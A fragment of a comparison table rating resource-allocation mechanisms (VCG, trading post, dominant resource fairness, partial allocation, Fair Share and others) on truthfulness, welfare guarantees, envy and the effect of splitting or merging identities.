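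| Uniform price, a = 1/4 | One bid | Yes | 8/9 | Possible | No | No effect | 0.91 |
| VCG | Whole valuation | Yes | Full welfare if honest | Possible | Yes | Merging can help | 1.00 |
| Trading post, equal budgets | Token bids on each resource | No | 1/2 of the best Nash welfare | Slight with linear valuations | No | Helps if each name gets tokens | 0.75 |
| Dominant resource fairness | Needs per task | No | About 1/m | None | Yes | Helps | 0.75 |
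| Partial allocation | Whole valuation | No | 1/e of each agent's proportionally fair value | None with linear or fixed-ratio valuations | Yes | Helps | 0.38 |
| First-come service | Amount used | No | 0.31 | Possible | No | No effect | – |
| Fair Share | Amount used | No | 0.47 | None | Yes, if the switch computes the equilibrium | Helps heavy users | – |
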